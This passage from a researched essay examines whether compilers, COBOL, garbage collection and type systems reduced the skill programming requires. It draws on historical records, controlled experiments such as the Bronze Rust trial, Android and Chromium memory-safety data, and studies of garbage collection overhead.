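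Programmers soon accepted Fortran. A year after its release, more than half of the IBM 704 installations in a survey used it for most of their problems. The resistance would probably have lasted longer if it had come mainly from pride. But managers may have overruled their programmers, and the survey doesn't show whether they did.

### What Fortran saved

The best contemporary figures come from Backus, in *Automatic Programming*, a paper he gave in 1958.

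| Finding | Where it came from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over half of installations used Fortran for more than half of their problems | A survey of 26 installations, out of about 60 equipped for Fortran | No account of how anyone chose the 26 |
| A debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much | Records of the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming company | One company, and different jobs in each language |
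| Programming often took a tenth of the elapsed time | Not stated | No number of cases |
| One Fortran statement produced seven machine instructions | An average that left out subroutines | Measures length, not effort |

Backus admitted that most installations could not give accurate costs, so the second row depends on a single company, an IBM subsidiary. A compiler that produced needlessly long programs would have a misleadingly low cost per instruction, but Backus said that compiled and handwritten programs for the same job were about equally long. The mix of jobs is a bigger problem, because the company compared many jobs done in Fortran with many others done in symbolic machine code, and its programmers may well have used Fortran for the mathematical jobs that suited it best.

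If the figure is right, the saving was large. Programming and debugging made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem by hand coding, so cutting them to a quarter of their former cost would lower the total by between 38% and 56%. IBM had promised a saving of more than half in 1954, and even this favourable evidence meets that promise only at the upper end of the range.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) gives an earlier, more dramatic example. A programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results, but he found the faulty statement from the output and corrected it. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus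 and colleagues warned that one case chosen by a system's developers is a poor measure of its usefulness. The case also looks unusual because each statement produced about 21 instructions, compared with the later average of seven, although the larger figure may include library routines.

Programmers still had to debug. The 1954 report made no special provision for finding errors in formulas, and Backus later called his group "hopelessly optimistic" on this point. The first operator's manual had five pages of general instructions and 32 pages of error stops, many with instructions to get off the machine, correct the formula and start again. Fortran II added fairly good syntax checks in 1958, but compiling was slow, and programmers looking for a mistake had to wait while the compiler optimised code they were about to change.

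### COBOL and the manager who could read programs

Businesses had different problems from laboratories: a payroll program does simple arithmetic on many records, and the people who know the payroll rules work in the accounts department. The committee that designed COBOL from 1959 therefore based it on English. Where a Fortran programmer might write `PAY = HOURS * RATE`, a COBOL programmer might write `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`.

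COBOL's designers wanted novices to be able to write programs in it and managers to be able to read them. Jean Sammet, one of the designers, discussed these aims in a history excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*. She and her colleagues expected English to make programs readable, but they never set criteria for readability or tested it. They also gave little thought to whether the language would be easy to learn.

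Even a manager who understands every sentence may not understand the program. The line about pay is clear, but it doesn't show whether HOURS already includes overtime or whether another part of the program changes RATE for night shifts. To check the payroll, the manager has to work out how the sentences affect one another, and English words help much less with that.

AIMACO, an earlier US Air Force system, also translated English-like statements into machine code. According to an account on hopl.info, it won over virtually all the sceptics in the command that used it and made "at least some progress" in showing that English helped managers and programmers communicate. The account gives no measurements of either effect.

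By 1965 COBOL's sellers were making a different argument, about the minimum skill a programmer needed. Haldar cites a briefing for managers in which Honeywell, a computer manufacturer, conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still write more efficient code than a COBOL compiler. Honeywell then asked how many such programmers were available, or even needed, at an average installation. The argument is reasonable, because an employer who can't find an expert can't benefit from the faster code the expert would have written. But these accounts of COBOL include no cost records like those of the Service Bureau Corporation. COBOL's wide use doesn't prove much either, since the US Department of Defense pressed for it on all machines.

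### The shortage of programmers

Employers still reported a shortage of programmers after compilers made programming cheaper. Ensmenger and Aspray, in *Software as Labor Process*, trace such complaints to a 1954 conference, before Fortran existed. Most people then thought programmers needed to be mathematicians, and speakers pointed out that the United States had only about 2,000 mathematicians with doctorates but already had 2,000 to 4,000 computing jobs. In 1967 a widely quoted estimate put the number of programmers at 100,000 and the immediate need at 50,000 more. *Fortune* magazine reported that some companies could not find experienced programmers at any price.

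Large employers trained their own programmers. The System Development Corporation, which wrote software for American air defence, trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts between 1956 and 1961. In one year it gave them more than 10,000 student-weeks of teaching, about four times what all the computer manufacturers could have offered in 1954. Private schools appeared in the mid-1960s, and many of them required only that students be 18, have a high school diploma and be able to pay. Service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

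Employers also looked for a test to identify good programmers. IBM introduced its Programmer Aptitude Test in 1955, and many personnel departments used it as a first filter for years. The research behind such tests was weak. Gerald Weinberg, who wrote a well-known book on the psychology of programming, said that nobody had shown any of them to be worth the cost of printing. A review of studies from the 1950s identified only qualities that would help in any office job, such as thinking logically and paying attention to detail. A degree in mathematics had no significant relation to performance as a programmer.

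This uncertainty makes the shortage hard to interpret. In 1968 a group that studied computer personnel complained of "growing hordes" of programmers and almost nonexistent standards, while employers complained that they could not find enough programmers. Both complaints could be true if high-level languages and short courses let more people write simple programs, so that employers had plenty of beginners but still lacked people who could run a large project. But employers who did not know what made a good programmer could hardly tell whether the job now required less skill.

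The shortage does not show that compilers created the demand either, because computers became much cheaper over the same years and companies bought them for larger and more complicated jobs. The growth does fit Bessen's argument that demand is elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs. Some early Fortran programs also suggest that the language created programming work that would not otherwise have existed. People who worked on a program for proving geometry theorems, which they expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions, told Backus that writing it in machine code would have been virtually impossible.

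Manufacturers presented new languages as a solution to the programmer shortage. General Electric claimed that its G-WIZ compiler would remove the need for programmers by letting managers write their own programs. Sellers of fourth-generation languages later made the same promise. IBM advertised its PL/1 language with "Susie Meyers", a young woman in a miniskirt who had never programmed before. It also promised existing programmers a brighter future, because they could concentrate more on the job and less on the language. In 1965 Willis Ware objected in the trade magazine *Datamation* that no improvement in languages would shorten the thinking and analysis that programming required. The shortage gives Ware's view some support, since employers kept looking for programmers as the new languages spread.

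### What the records can say about skill

The savings are fairly well documented, despite the weak sources, but the evidence on skill is much thinner. The programmer who wrote 47 statements after a day's course could estimate how long the job would have taken by hand, so he almost certainly knew how to program already. According to the 1954 report, "the average programmer" would be able to follow a procedure written in Fortran after an hour's course in the notation. In 1978 Backus joked that this might have reflected the programmers of the time more than the language. Both examples concern people who already had the skill that Fortran was supposed to make unnecessary.

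IBM intended engineers and scientists to write their own programs. Backus's 1958 paper lists jet engine design, weather prediction and other fields that used Fortran, but it doesn't record whether the engineers wrote the programs or gave the problems to a programmer. IBM was also ambiguous about who would benefit. Its *General Information Manual FORTRAN* (1961) called machine languages hard to learn, which suggests help for newcomers, but its *Fortran Programmer's Primer* offered to relieve "the programmer" of clerical work. The *Primer* counted optimisation among the tasks handed to the machine, although the priesthood of programmers had thought of it as the most inventive part of their job.

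By the early programmers' own account, Fortran took over the hardest part of their job. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating an occupation's hardest task lets more people in and lowers pay. Many more people did become programmers, but *Fortune* reported in 1967 that competition for them had driven salaries up. The records fit two explanations. Demand may have grown fast enough to absorb the newcomers, or the early programmers may have been wrong to think that coding a program efficiently was harder than planning it.

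Some knowledge of the machine also stayed useful. The 1954 report explained how to place parentheses so that the compiler would recognise a repeated calculation and do it only once, and warned that loops built without the DO statement would run less efficiently. A programmer who knew how the compiler worked could therefore get a faster program from the same formulas, so Fortran was a leaky abstraction from the beginning. Fortran III later let programmers mix machine instructions with Fortran statements for operations the language did not provide, although IBM made it available to only about 20 installations.

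The attempt to separate coding from planning also predates Fortran. In textbooks written between 1947 and 1949, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided programming into six steps. A scientist, usually a man, would do the first five, from stating the problem mathematically to analysing how the machine would carry out the program. A coder would then write out the instructions. On ENIAC, an early American computer, the coders were almost always women. Ensmenger and Aspray write that the women often had to go back to the analysis to finish the coding, and that some scientists ended up leaving all six steps to them. If coding could not be done without planning, a compiler that did the coding would probably leave the planning to the same person, who would still need most of their skill.

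The record includes little from the coders and programmers themselves. Manufacturers wrote the manuals and reported the savings, and managers wrote much of the trade press. Both had reason to exaggerate how far a new language would reduce the need for skilled programmers. Philip Kraft later used such statements to argue that managers were deskilling programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray object that the statements describe what managers hoped for more than what happened. None of these documents reports a trial in which similar programmers did the same job with and without a compiler.

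## Controlled experiments on garbage collection and language design

In 2022, 62 years after McCarthy described garbage collection, Coblenz and colleagues published an experiment in which they randomly assigned people to program with or without it and gave them all the same task. They knew of no earlier study of how much easier garbage collection makes programming. They used Rust, which has no garbage collector, so they could add one as an optional library, called Bronze, and leave the rest of the language unchanged. A comparison of students using Java with students using C would have been hard to interpret because those languages differ in many other ways.

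### Why shared data is awkward in Rust

Besides giving each value a single owner, Rust limits changes to it. At any moment a program may hold many references that can only read a value, or a single reference that can change it, but not both. This stops one part of a program from altering data while another part is reading it. In *Garbage Collection for Rust*, Hughes and Tratt (2025) note that many programs written under these rules are as short as they would be in a garbage-collected language. The rules cause difficulty when several parts of a program need to own the same value.

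The students had to simulate turtles living on a university campus. Suppose that two turtles, Ada and Ben, have a child called Cleo. The finished program needs four lasting routes to Cleo's record:

```
campus list -------------+
Ada's list of children --+--> Cleo
Ben's list of children --+
index of names ----------+
```

The record also has to change, because the assignment included a function for teaching a turtle's children. If the campus list owns Cleo and the other three lists borrow references to her, the compiler rejects code that changes her record while those references exist.

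The usual solution is to wrap Cleo's record twice, as `Rc<RefCell<Turtle>>`. The outer wrapper uses reference counting to let the record have several owners, and the inner wrapper postpones the check on changes until the program runs. The programmer must work out where each wrapper goes and when to copy, borrow or return a reference. Some programmers instead keep all the turtles in one list and refer to them by position. Positions become outdated when turtles leave, and Hughes and Tratt write that a programmer who handles this by hand "ends up writing a partial GC". The assignment ruled out using such a list. Bronze users wrote `GcRef<Turtle>`, copied the reference like any other value, and could change Cleo through any of the copies.

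### The Bronze trial

The course was compulsory for second-year students and had 633 students. Of these, 385 signed up for the study in return for a little extra credit. Coblenz and colleagues randomly assigned 190 to Bronze and 195 to ordinary Rust, and analysed results from 139 in the Bronze group and 194 in the Rust group. Almost all the students were new to Rust. They had four lectures on it and then 12 days for the tasks.

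The first task after the split was to keep a list of turtles, with operations such as finding the fastest walker. Each turtle had one obvious owner, and the groups did not differ significantly in their times or in how many got full marks.

Bronze users were more likely to finish the second task, the one with Cleo, with full marks. The odds of doing so (the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing) were 0.41 times as high without Bronze as with it. Among students who completed every task, Bronze users took a median of 4 hours on this one and the others took 12. The Bronze users then had to repeat it without Bronze, which took a median of 8 hours and used up the time they had saved. The groups did not differ significantly in total time or in the share of students who completed the whole assignment, which was just over half in each group.

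By the end, 64 of the 89 Bronze users who answered the question strongly agreed that garbage collection makes writing Rust programs easier. But the Bronze group didn't like Rust any better than the other group did. One student compared removing the collector to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", because fixing one error produced others.

The completion rate matters more than the hours for judging the skill floor. A tool that only saves time lets the same people do more, whereas a rise in the number who finish suggests that the task takes less skill. The deadline makes the two harder to separate, since a student who needed 20 hours and had 15 counts as a failure. Still, sharing mutable data was the hardest part of this assignment, and Bronze removed most of the difficulty. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating the hardest part of a job lets more people enter the occupation.

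### Dropouts and a collector that never collected

The analysis left out 51 of the 190 students assigned to Bronze (40 withdrew and 11 handed in code for both versions) but only one of the 195 assigned to ordinary Rust. If the students missing from the Bronze group were weaker, the results would make Bronze look better than it is.

As a rough calculation, suppose half of the ordinary-Rust group finished the harder task. The odds ratio then implies that about 71% of the remaining Bronze users did. If all 51 missing students had stayed and failed, the Bronze figure would have been about 52%, almost eliminating the advantage. This worst case is probably too pessimistic. Of the 41 students who withdrew, 24 said they thought the version without garbage collection would be easier, perhaps because Bronze users had to do an extra part. Their withdrawal seems to reflect a sensible reading of the instructions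 more than a lack of ability.

The times are also uncertain because students reported their own hours and nobody checked them. The medians of 4 and 12 hours come from the 149 students who completed every task, which for Bronze users meant solving the hard problem both with and without Bronze. The 4-hour median therefore includes only Bronze users who could also manage without it, and a typical Bronze user may have needed longer. Coblenz and colleagues argue that dropouts can't explain a threefold difference, and it would take a very uneven loss of students to produce one.

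The version of Bronze that the students used never released memory. Their programs were too small to run out, so this didn't affect the assignment, but it meant the trial couldn't measure the overhead of collection. Hughes and Tratt later built a working collector for Rust, though it isn't ready for production use. It took about half as long as a common form of reference counting on a test that builds many tree structures, but about 2.4 times as long on tests of the search program ripgrep.

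While their paper was under review, Coblenz and colleagues discovered that a program could use Bronze to obtain two references that could both change the same value, which Rust forbids. They corrected the interface and adapted 43 student submissions to it by hand. Most needed only some extra calls to borrow a value. The main result would probably hold, but the corrected Bronze takes a little more work to use.

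A bigger difficulty is that the trial compared Bronze with ordinary Rust rather than with C. Students using ordinary Rust had to design two data structures that Bronze users did not need, and the researchers think much of the benefit came from this simpler design. C programmers would not have faced that problem, because C lets a program store Cleo's address in four places. Their difficulty comes later, when they have to decide whether it is safe to free her record. The trial therefore measured the benefit of avoiding Rust's ownership rules, not of avoiding `malloc` and `free`, so its threefold difference is a poor guide to how much time Java saved people who had been writing C.

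### Did Bronze users learn less?

Coblenz and colleagues had worried that students with a collector would avoid learning about ownership, but both groups reported learning similar amounts. The researchers point out that much of the assignment required understanding ownership even with Bronze. The course also made Bronze users repeat the hard task without it, which an employer would have little reason to do. We don't know what these students would have learned if they had stopped after four hours.

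People are also poor judges of what they have learned from a compiler that corrects them. One student in the trial described fixing errors "by listening to the compiler" without understanding them. In *A Grounded Conceptual Model for Ownership Types in Rust*, Crichton, Gray and Krishnamurthi (2023) measured understanding better by asking 36 people who had finished a standard Rust textbook what was wrong with short functions that the compiler rejects.

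In 64% of cases, the readers could say roughly what error the compiler would report, and in 46% they could repair the function. In 31%, they could write a program in which the rejected function would do damage if the compiler accepted it, but they could correctly explain the damage in only 15%. One function returned a reference to memory that the program had already released. A third of those who tried it thought that calling the function would itself break memory safety, but the harm comes from using the reference afterwards.

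These learners had learned the rules but not what they protect against. Rust makes programmers think about memory much more than Java does, so even a tool that requires this thinking can leave people without the knowledge behind it. Teaching explains part of the gap. When the researchers wrote a new textbook chapter that showed what would go wrong without the compiler's checks, average scores on a multiple-choice version of the test rose from 48% to 57% among 342 readers. But the review *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (2023) concludes that Rust's ownership rules are hard to learn, and cites studies in which experienced developers also struggled with them.

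### Seven languages and a telephone puzzle

High-level languages usually relieve the programmer of several burdens at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) compared 80 programs written for the same task. Each digit stood for certain letters, and the program had to turn phone numbers into words from a dictionary of 73,113 entries.

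Programs in the scripting languages Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl took a median of 3.1 hours to write, compared with 10.0 hours for programs in C, C++ and Java. The scripts were also about half as long, with no clear difference in reliability. However, they ran more slowly in some phases. C and C++ programs loaded the dictionary five to ten times faster than the scripts.

Java has a garbage collector but belonged to the slow group, so garbage collection alone can't explain the scripts' advantage. Java was new at the time, though, and its programmers had less experience with it, which probably made it look worse. Prechelt saw a more striking difference in how people designed their programs. Most script programmers used associative arrays, tables that look up a value by its key, which were built into their languages. Almost everyone using C, C++ or Java wrote the search by hand, although the Java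 and C++ libraries contained similar tables. A good part of the scripts' advantage seems to have come from having a suitable tool where programmers would easily notice it.

The threefold gap is uncertain because Prechelt compared two quite different groups of people. Master's students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs, and the experimenter timed their work. Volunteers from internet newsgroups wrote the scripts and reported their own hours, and one of them had read the puzzle two weeks before starting. Prechelt checked the reported hours against the rule of thumb that programmers write about the same number of lines per hour in any language. Most looked plausible, and he concluded that the scripts took about half as long to write, a more cautious estimate than the medians suggest.

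Some of the volunteers, including a chip designer, a system administrator and a social scientist, called themselves beginners in their scripting language or had little training in programming. This is weak evidence of democratisation, because people who tried the puzzle and gave up presumably sent in nothing. Skill still mattered a great deal. In Perl, the typical programmer in the slower half took 3.2 times as long as the typical programmer in the faster half, about the same as the gap between the two groups of languages.

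### What trips up a complete beginner

Stefik and Siebert (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, studied people who had never written code, whereas everyone who solved the telephone puzzle could already program. In the larger of two experiments, they gave each of 72 students sample programs in one of six languages, without explaining what each line did, and asked them to write six small programs. One of the languages was a placebo called Randomo, in which random symbols replaced most of the keywords. For example, a colon replaced "if".

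| Language | Average share of the code correct |
|---|---|
| Ruby | 56% |
| Python | 53% |
| Quorum | 51% |
| Perl | 43% |
| Java | 40% |
| Randomo | 34% |

Ruby, Python and Quorum users did significantly better than users of Randomo, whose symbols were chosen at random, but Perl and Java users did not. With only 11 to 13 people per language, this doesn't prove that Java is as hard to use as Randomo, though it is a poor result for a language that many universities taught to beginners. Stefik and Siebert designed Quorum themselves, and its third place slightly eases the concern that the study was biased in its favor.

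Small differences in syntax had large effects on how often people wrote code correctly. Many languages use `==` to test whether two things are equal, because `=` already means "store this value". Only one of 48 people using such a language wrote `==` correctly in the task that needed it, while 67% of Quorum users wrote the plain `=` correctly. Similarly, 58% of people placed Quorum's `repeat` correctly, compared with about 18% for Ruby's `for`. But English words didn't always help, and in one position only 8% of Quorum users placed `then` correctly. COBOL's designers had relied on English without testing it, and this experiment suggests that they needed to test each word.

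Ruby, Python, Perl and Java all release memory automatically, so the differences between them come from other features. In their first two hours, beginners struggle with how to write a loop or a comparison, and a garbage collector can't help with that. It reduces the skill programmers need later, when programs have enough shared data for memory to become a problem. Even in Ruby, people got only a little over half of the code right, and the tasks tested their ability to write down a solution more than their ability to think of one.

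### Rules that slow beginners and help everyone else

Static types give the programmer more to do. In a statically typed language such as Java, the programmer declares what kind of value each variable holds, and the compiler rejects a program that uses, say, a customer where it needs a date. In a dynamically typed language such as Python, the mistake appears only when that line runs. The beginners Stefik and Siebert tested placed type declarations correctly only about half the time.

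More experienced people seem to gain from the extra work. In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) asked 36 people, mostly students, to do nine tasks twice, once in Java and once in Groovy, a similar language that they used without type declarations. The tasks involved an undocumented program of about 30 classes (the units into which Java code is divided) that the participants had not written. Thirty-three people finished.

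| Kind of task | Median time, Java | Median time, Groovy | Tasks on which types helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and use unfamiliar classes | 8 to 12 minutes | 9 to 17 minutes | 4 of 5 |
| Fix a type error | 2 to 3 minutes | 13 to 14 minutes | 2 of 2 |
| Fix an error of logic | 5 to 17 minutes | 5 to 11 minutes | 0 of 2 |
| All nine tasks | 82 minutes | 122 minutes | 6 of 9 |

People are usually faster the second time they do a task, which complicates these figures. Hanenberg and colleagues disguised the program between rounds, turning a video game into an email client with the same structure, and had about half the group start with each language. The firmest evidence comes from three tasks on which people were faster in Java even when they did Groovy second, with the benefit of practice. These were the two tasks with type errors and the one with the most unfamiliar classes. The researchers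 also removed hints about types from variable names and gave people a simple text editor. Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) warn that the navigation and code completion in modern editors could drastically change such results.

Earlier experiments gave weaker or opposite results. Prechelt and Tichy had people use two C compilers, only one of which checked that the values passed to a function had the right types. Working without the check made people about 10% slower, according to The Shape of Code's *evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014), but differences between individuals were about five times as large. In 2010 Hanenberg had 49 people spend about 27 hours each writing a parser, a program that works out the structure of text. Of these, 24 used a statically typed version of a language invented for the study and 25 used a dynamically typed version, according to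 Wadler's *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems* (2011). The dynamically typed group finished the first part sooner, and the groups did about equally well on the rest.

The kind of work helps explain why these results differ. Static types brought no visible benefit in the telephone puzzle and the parser, which were new programs that one person wrote alone. They helped when people had to navigate somebody else's code, which professionals do often and beginners rarely do. A language that demands less can therefore reduce the skill needed to write a first program while making a large program harder to maintain.

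### From an assignment to a job

Several of Wadler's readers, one of them a senior engineer, objected that a person working alone on a small parser can keep the whole program in their head. Large systems outlast the people who wrote them, and no one can keep all of one in mind. The experiments with static types suggest that this difference changes which tools help, so the Bronze result may not carry over to large systems either. Memory errors in a large program often involve code by several people, so a garbage collector might save more time there than it did for the students. But it might save less for experienced Rust programmers, who have already learned to design around the ownership rules.

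Even with a reliable estimate for one task, we would know little about the effect on a whole job unless we knew how much of the job consists of such tasks. If sharing changeable data takes up a tenth of a programmer's week, doing it in a third of the time frees about 7% of the week. But if that work is what keeps other people out of the job, removing it could greatly affect who gets hired and what they earn. A trial can measure the hours and, with a suitable deadline, how many people manage the task, but it can't show whether employers then hire different people, pay them less or give them harder work.

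Effects on lasting knowledge would be easier to test than effects on pay, but none of these experiments followed people long enough. Researchers could bring both groups back a year later, give them a garbage-collected program that slowly fills its memory, and see who can find the cause.

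## Evidence from software in use on bugs, slowdowns and knowledge of the lower layer

Professional programmers wrote large parts of Windows, Chrome and Android in C and C++, and Microsoft and Google have tracked the resulting security flaws for years. Their records cover much larger programs and longer periods than any of the experiments, although nobody assigned the languages at random.

Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reports that memory errors cause about 70% of the flaws that the company fixes and enters in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities each year, a share that had barely changed in more than a decade. Chromium's *Memory safety* gives the same figure for the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, based on 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015. Half of the memory errors, about 320 bugs, came from using memory after it had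 been freed. Garbage collection prevents those errors, but it doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory, which Java prevents by checking every array access. A garbage collector alone would therefore have prevented roughly a third of Chromium's serious bugs.

### Why experts kept making memory errors

Microsoft's programmers had training, intense code review and tools that search code for errors before it runs. The bugs in Chromium were spread evenly across the code, so they can't have come from just a few weak teams.

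One of Microsoft's examples, a 2017 flaw in its Edge browser, shows how hard such errors are to see. Some C++ code saved the address of data belonging to a JavaScript object and then converted another value to a number. That conversion could run more JavaScript from the web page, which could make the object release its data. The C++ code then still used the saved address. JavaScript's garbage collector didn't prevent this because it tracked whole objects and had no record of an address pointing inside one. To avoid the bug, the programmer had to remember that converting a value to a number might run code from the web page.

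Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports a historical density of close to one memory-safety vulnerability per thousand lines of Android's C and C++ code. A programmer who got 999 of every thousand lines right would still leave about 50 vulnerabilities in a component of 50,000 lines, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker either can or can't do a task. Managing memory by hand doesn't fit this well, because experts could do it almost every time, but not reliably enough. Microsoft acknowledges that many experienced programmers can write correct low-level code, but calls it "near impossible" to write memory-safe code in the traditional languages at scale. A tool that takes over such a task lets cheaper workers match the experts and also makes possible a level of safety that the experts didn't reach. That is a good reason not to regret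 losing the skill for its own sake, though programmers may have learned other things from practising it.

### Android after 2019

Google began to move new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019. That year, memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) reported that the share had dropped to 24%, and Vander Stoep reports that it fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google also counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and projected 36 for 2024, so growth in other kinds of flaw can't alone explain the smaller share.

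Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so the size of the drop is surprising. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average and new code starts with density *d*, the density after *t* years is

*d* × e^(−*t*/λ).

If vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of λ = 2.5 years, Google's figure for its own projects, new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With a longer average lifetime, taken from a study of open-source software, it has 3.4 times as many. Google could therefore remove most of the risk by changing the language of new code and leaving most old code alone. It has also tried rewriting some old code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help convert giflib,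 a C library, to Rust. Google also worked on making the old code safer during these years, which probably accounts for some of the fall in vulnerabilities.

The figures for Rust are more dramatic but are based on a single vulnerability. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. People have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, so the true number is probably higher. But even with six vulnerabilities, the density would be more than 800 times lower than for C and C++.

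Reviewers also spent about 25% less time on changes in Rust than on changes in C++, and Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, so these differences are probably not due to better programmers choosing Rust. Teams may still have chosen Rust for the parts of Android where it worked well.

Android's memory-safe languages include Java and Kotlin, which use garbage collection, and Rust, which doesn't. The Android figures therefore show that programmers no longer have to be reliable at managing memory, though those using Rust still have to think about ownership.

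### A dispute over 729 GitHub projects

Researchers have also looked for a link between programming languages and bugs of every kind. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues published a study of 729 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and adjusted for project size and age, among other things. Eleven languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average. The researchers called the effects modest and warned that factors such as project size mattered far more. Many later writers nevertheless cited the study as evidence that some languages cause fewer bugs.

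Emery Berger and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis in 2019 and only partly succeeded. The original study had counted files ending in ".ts" as TypeScript code, but many of them held translations of a program's menus and messages. The new team had people check a sample of the supposed bug fixes, and 36% were not fixes. After corrections, only four of the eleven languages still had a significant association with bugs, and the effects were tiny. Ray's team replied that Berger's had largely replicated the original results, since both found small effects that should be treated with caution.

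The Android data avoid some of these problems. Security staff examine each vulnerability, whereas Ray's team inferred bugs from the wording of commit messages, and the comparison follows one product over time. The two sets of results are still compatible. Memory errors made up only about 5% of the bug fixes in Ray's data, so a language that prevented all of them would reduce the total by about 5%, which a study with so many mislabelled fixes could easily miss. They make up a much larger share of security records because attackers can do more with them than with most bugs.

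### What the collector costs

Garbage collectors prevent these errors but use extra memory and processor time. Java programs have no calls to `free`, which makes it hard to compare a collector with manual memory management. For *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management* (2005), Hertz and Berger ran each Java program once to record when it stopped using each object or could no longer reach it. They then ran it again in a simulated computer that freed every object at the recorded moment. A good collector ran as fast as this manual method when it had five times as much memory. It was 17% slower on average with three times as much, and nearly 70% slower with twice as much.

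Extra memory helps because the program can run for longer between collections. Suppose a program always keeps 100 megabytes of live data. With 200 megabytes of memory, it must collect each time it has created another 100 megabytes of objects. With 500 megabytes, it can create 400 megabytes of objects between collections, so it collects a quarter as often, and tracing the live data takes about the same time in each collection.

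Those results are old, and they compare garbage collection with a programmer who never frees memory too early or forgets to free it. In *Distilling the Real Cost of Production Garbage Collectors* (2021), Cai, Blackburn and colleagues used a simpler method on real computers. They ran the same program with several collectors, subtracted the processor cycles used while the program was paused for collection, and took the lowest remainder as an estimate of what the program would use with no collection. For one database program, a collector called Parallel used 108.33 billion cycles, 4.46 billion of them during pauses, which left an estimate of 103.87 billion. Shenandoah, a newer collector that keeps pauses short, used 218.72 billion in total. Shenandoah thus added at least 111% to the cycles the program needed, while Parallel added about 4%.

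| Study | Memory available | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Hertz and Berger | 2, 3 and 5 times what manual management used | Nearly 70%, 17% and none |
| Cai and colleagues | 2.4 times the minimum the program needs | 7% to 82%, depending on the collector |
| Cai and colleagues | 6 times the minimum | 3% to 23% |
| Blackburn and colleagues | Up to 6 times the minimum | 9% at best |

The last row comes from *Rethinking Java Performance Analysis* (Blackburn, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which tested a later version of Java on 22 programs. Even in the best case, garbage collection added at least 15% to total processor time, some of it on parts of the processor that the program wasn't using. The two newer studies don't show what a company would save by switching to C, because `malloc` and `free` also take time.

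Blackburn and colleagues were most struck that these overheads had "largely gone unnoticed", and they blame researchers' poor measuring habits. The fact that so few people noticed also suggests that most Java programmers can ignore the collector. Their employers pay for somewhat bigger computers, and the programmers don't have to learn how the collector works. Inside Java's *Dissecting the CPU-Memory Relationship in Garbage Collection* (2026) introduces an interface, added in Java 26, for measuring the collector's use of the processor.

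### Discord's two-minute pauses

Some programmers can't ignore garbage collection. The chat company Discord used a service written in Go, a garbage-collected language, to track which messages each user had read. In 2020 the engineer Jesse Howarth described how the service slowed down sharply about every two minutes. It held millions of records in memory and discarded few of them, so there was very little garbage to collect.

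Discord's engineers read Go's source code and learned that Go forces a collection at least every two minutes, however little new memory the program has used. Each time, the collector had to trace all the live records to find the few dead ones, just as McCarthy's collector would have had to mark A, B, D and E to find C. Changing the collector's settings didn't help. Keeping fewer records in memory made the slowdowns smaller, but the service had to fetch records from its database more often. In the end the engineers rewrote the service in Rust, which frees a record as soon as the program drops it, and the slowdowns disappeared. The newest version of Go they had tried dated from 2018, so a later one might have worked better.

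Finding the cause required knowing how the program used memory and how a tracing garbage collector works. A programmer who knew only the Go language would have seen the service slow down for no visible reason.

### Spolsky's law and the Java schools

In 2002, Joel Spolsky, a programmer who ran a software company, proposed what he called the law of leaky abstractions: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." He concluded that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning, because they need to understand the lower layer when it causes trouble. He therefore thought that becoming a proficient programmer would get harder as the tools improved. Haldar makes much the same argument in *Automating software engineering*, and gives the unpredictable pauses of garbage collectors as an example. He thinks people who build systems need to understand all the layers.

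Discord's experience supports the law, but the conclusion about learning holds only if leaks are frequent or the programmer who encounters one has nobody to ask.

In 2005 Spolsky complained about universities that taught only Java. Pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) and recursion (functions that call themselves) had long driven many students out of computer science, and he thought Java courses let students avoid both. He admitted that most modern code doesn't need pointers and that they are dangerous in finished products, but he believed that working with them trained people to think at several levels of abstraction at once. As an employer, he also wanted universities to filter out students who couldn't think this way.

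Spolsky's claim that hard courses filter students is weaker than his claim that they train them. A hard course can sort students without teaching them anything they will use, and a hard course on another subject might sort them equally well. The claim about training is more plausible, and if it is right, students taught Java instead of C miss that training. Testing it would require comparing similar students who had and hadn't learned C, preferably on problems that involve neither language. Spolsky relied on his experience of interviewing graduates.

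Programmers who have worked with such graduates disagree. In a discussion below his post *Is software de-skilling programmers?*, the writer Nicholas Carr suggested that automation can "benefit the master, but harm the apprentice". One reader said that colleagues who had started with object-oriented languages struggled with low-level signal-processing code. Another reader, Rob, had sometimes found it hard to train junior colleagues who lacked knowledge he considered fundamental, but had concluded that in many cases they didn't need it. He pointed out that web developers who couldn't search through a program's raw memory still did useful work, and that specialists could handle the rare problems at lower levels. Both may be right, since one was writing about signal processing and the other mostly about the web.

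### How often the lower layer intrudes

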